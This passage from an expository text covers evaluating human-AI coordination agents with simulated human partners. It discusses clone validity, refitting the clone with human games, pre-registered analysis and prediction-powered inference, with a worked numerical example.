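The self-play agent came last with every kind of partner, which inflates the correlations. Among the other four agents, the correlation was 0.20 for the clone and −0.80 for the trained self-play agents. The choice of partner mattered less in Coordination Ring, where the correlations for all five agents were 0.90, 0.90 and 0.70.

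The partners with hidden rewards did best, but the researchers made them much as Yu and colleagues had made the training partners for the hidden-preferences agent. That similarity could favour this agent, although it also came first with people. The ranking of agents with people is also uncertain. In the Counter Circuit study by Biswas and colleagues, people scored highest with COLE and lowest with Fictitious Co-Play, nearly the reverse of the order here. The two studies used different participants, and perhaps different trained copies of each agent, so their results can differ.

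Some researchers already use more than one kind of test partner. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) adds strong trained agents because a clone trained on limited data has limited ability. Kang and colleagues report scores with copies, agents trained by other methods, clones and people. Publishing each ranking separately helps because an average could hide a reversal. Even if the rankings with simulated partners all agree, they could differ from the ranking with people, for instance if none of the simulated partners adapts during a game.

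### Predict people who are playing with the new agent

A clone fitted to games between people may predict such games well but fail when one player is an unfamiliar agent. To test for this, researchers record people playing with the new agent and compare the clone's loss on the people's moves with its loss on held-out games between people. A much higher loss on the games with the agent means that the agent has created situations, or provoked responses, that the clone doesn't represent. Carroll and colleagues ran a version of this check in 2019.

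It also helps to calculate the loss separately for each agent and for important situations, such as two players blocking each other. Most moves in a game are easy to predict, so a low average loss can hide poor predictions in the few situations that decide the score.

Researchers need to take similar care with language models, whose training data may include descriptions of the experiment. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 studies that compared language models with human participants. Only one of the studies compared them on scenarios that were new to the model.

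A simulated customer can predict most results correctly and still make two equally good agents look different. Suppose two agents each succeed with 60% of people. In 10% of the first agent's runs, the simulated customer succeeds where a person would have failed. In 10% of the second agent's runs, it fails where a person would have succeeded. It gives the right result 90% of the time with both agents, but their simulated success rates are 70% and 50%.

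Hullman and colleagues describe a related demonstration by Egami and colleagues, in which a language model's labels were 90% accurate. Treating those labels as human ones biased the resulting estimate by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Inferring a person's goals raises a similar problem. Hong and colleagues proved that a model of a person can be very close to their actual behaviour and still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward.

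### Record people with the finished agent and refit the model

If a clone predicts people badly when they play with the new agent, researchers can add those games to its data and refit it. They can then train another agent with the refitted clone and compare the two agents by having each play with people who took part in neither set of recordings. Carroll and colleagues proposed repeating this cycle but did not run it.

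An agent might often stop in a doorway, for example, when people in the original recordings did so only twice. The clone's response to a blocked doorway would then rest on very little evidence. A few dozen games between people and the agent might supply hundreds of examples of whether people wait, go round or give up. The clone can then be refitted with these games and used to train a new agent. If the new agent plays very differently from the old one, or a different training method now performs best, the old clone's errors probably affected the original result.

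Researchers need to keep some of the new participants' games out of the refit, or the same people would help to build the model and to judge it. Refitting also can't capture every change, because the new data show how people responded to the old agent, and people may respond differently to its replacement or after more practice.

### Test with people and fix the analysis in advance

Before anyone plays, researchers should write down which agents they will compare, how many people will take part and how they will measure success. They should also write down which games they will exclude and what result would contradict the simulation. These choices can matter as much as the simulated human. In the 2019 study, for example, the clone-trained agent's lead over self-play was significant only when the analysis left out the uncooperative players' games.

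Simmons and colleagues have written such a plan for their Lunar Lander study. Each person will play 20 games alone, 20 with each of four types of agent, and another 20 alone. There are ten separately trained copies of each type, and each copy will play with ten people. The researchers will model the average scores as

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_j + u_i + v_{j,k_i} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is person $i$'s score with agent type $j$, and $\beta_0$ is the expected score with a typical agent trained with delayed partners. The study is meant to measure $\beta_j$, the difference that another type makes. The term $u_i$ is the person's skill, $v_{j,k_i}$ is the quality of the copy they play with, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything else. Without $v_{j,k_i}$, one unusually good training run could look like evidence for a better method.

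The plan also defines success as agents trained with delayed partners significantly outperforming all three other types. A pilot suggested that people tend to land either consistently or hardly ever, so the researchers have decided how to change the model if skill falls into two groups.

A small human study can miss rare faults. If an agent fails with none of 50 people, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, because about one in 20 studies of that size would miss a fault that common. The result also applies only to people like the participants. If the study is too small for a precise answer, researchers may be able to combine it with a larger simulation.

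### Correcting a large simulation with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human results to measure a simulation's average error, then subtracts that error from the result of a much larger simulation. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for machine-learning predictions in general. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that, for an average, it is the same as a method survey statisticians had published by 1976.

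Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often a customer-service agent succeeds with people. It runs $N$ tasks with simulated customers only. On another $n$ tasks, both a simulated customer and a person try the same task with the agent. If $f$ is the simulated result and $Y$ is the person's, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(X_i) - Y_i\big].$$

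$\tilde X_i$ is a task from the large simulation and $X_i$ is one from the paired runs. The first average is the simulated success rate, and the second is how much the simulation overstates success.

Suppose 1,000 simulated runs succeed 80% of the time. In 50 paired runs, the simulated customer succeeds in 39 and people in 33.

| | Person succeeds | Person fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated customer succeeds** | 32 | 7 |
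| **Simulated customer fails** | 1 | 10 |

The simulation overstates success by $(7-1)/50 = 0.12$, so the corrected estimate is $0.80 - 0.12 = 0.68$. Its standard error, which measures the uncertainty from the limited number of runs, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{s^2_f}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1456}{50} + \frac{0.16}{1000}} \approx 0.055.$$

The first variance, 0.1456, is for the differences within pairs, and the second, 0.16, is for the simulated results. The 50 human runs alone would give an estimate of 0.66 with a standard error of 0.067.

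| Data used | Estimated success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 80% | 78% to 82% |
| People only | 66% | 53% to 79% |
| Simulation corrected with people | 68% | 57% to 79% |

The simulation's narrow interval reflects only chance variation among its own runs, not its error in predicting how real people behave. The corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 73 human runs, and the simulation saved the laboratory about 23 of them.

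The saving depends on how closely simulated and human results match from task to task. If they had the same success rates as in the example but were otherwise unrelated, the standard error would be about 0.090, worse than ignoring the simulation. A later version called PPI++ avoids this by giving the simulation a weight, $\lambda$. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that, for an average, it amounts to starting with the human result and adding an adjustment:

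$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n).$$

$\bar Y$ is the human success rate, and $\bar f_N$ and $\bar f_n$ are the simulated rates in the large sample and the paired runs. With $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is $0.66 + (0.80 - 0.78) = 0.68$, as before, and with $\lambda = 0$ it uses only the human runs. The best weight in the example is about 0.7, which lowers the standard error slightly, to 0.052.

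*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a simulation reduces the required human sample by a fraction of about $R^2$, the share of the variation in human results that the simulation explains. In the example, $R^2$ is about 0.41. A clone in a single Overcooked kitchen would probably reduce the sample much less, because it plays in the same general way every time and is little help in predicting which people will score well.

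### What the correction assumes

The method doesn't require the simulated human to be accurate, but its basic version does depend on how researchers choose the tasks and participants. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) tested the method independently and found that its confidence intervals were reliable, while those of an earlier correction were reliable only under much stronger assumptions.

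- The paired tasks and the simulated tasks must come from the same population. If the laboratory gives people only easy tasks, it will measure the wrong correction. The participants must also represent the people the laboratory wants to know about.
- The researchers must not have fitted the simulated human to the paired results. If they need the same human data for both purposes, they can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which fits the model several times and, each time, leaves out the part of the data that it will predict.
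- The pairs must be independent. Ten people who each try five tasks do not supply 50 independent results, because each person's results tend to be alike.
- There must be enough pairs for the standard error to be reliable. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* found noticeable errors in its formulas with fewer than 20.

Researchers must also assign participants to agents without looking at the results so far. A laboratory breaks this condition if it keeps sending participants to whichever agents seem closest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of the method in AI evaluation assume a fixed sampling scheme, and presents a version for ranking language models that doesn't need one.

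Mozer also warns about simulations whose errors differ between groups, which matters when researchers compare agents. If simulated customers overstate one agent's success by 12 points and another's by 2, applying one correction to both would leave a false difference of 10 points. Each agent therefore needs its own paired runs. With 50 pairs for each of two agents like the one in the example, the standard error of the difference is about 7.8 points, so a true difference of less than about 15 points could easily go undetected.

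### When a simulated human is enough

Some conclusions do not depend on how closely a simulated human resembles people. If an agent crashes when its partner puts a dish on a counter, the programmer can reproduce the crash and fix it without knowing how often people put dishes on counters. Simulated participants can also help prepare a human study. Hullman and colleagues suggest using them to find instructions that people might misunderstand and to choose the most promising of several designs.

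Simulation can also be enough to discard an agent that clearly fails, such as one that cannot finish a dish with any simulated partner, skilled or unskilled. A low score with one clone is a weaker reason to discard an agent, because people may be able to work around habits that the clone cannot.

A single simulated example can prove that a failure is possible. Chan and colleagues' short-sighted walker on the ice proves that an observer that assumes Boltzmann choice can become more wrong as it watches, even if no real person behaves exactly like the walker. The example doesn't show how often this happens with people.

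Simulation is much less reliable for confirming that people will show an effect. Hullman and colleagues report results from Cui and colleagues, who used language models to repeat 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant with people. If a single model had both rates, a significant result from it would be no evidence that people show the effect.
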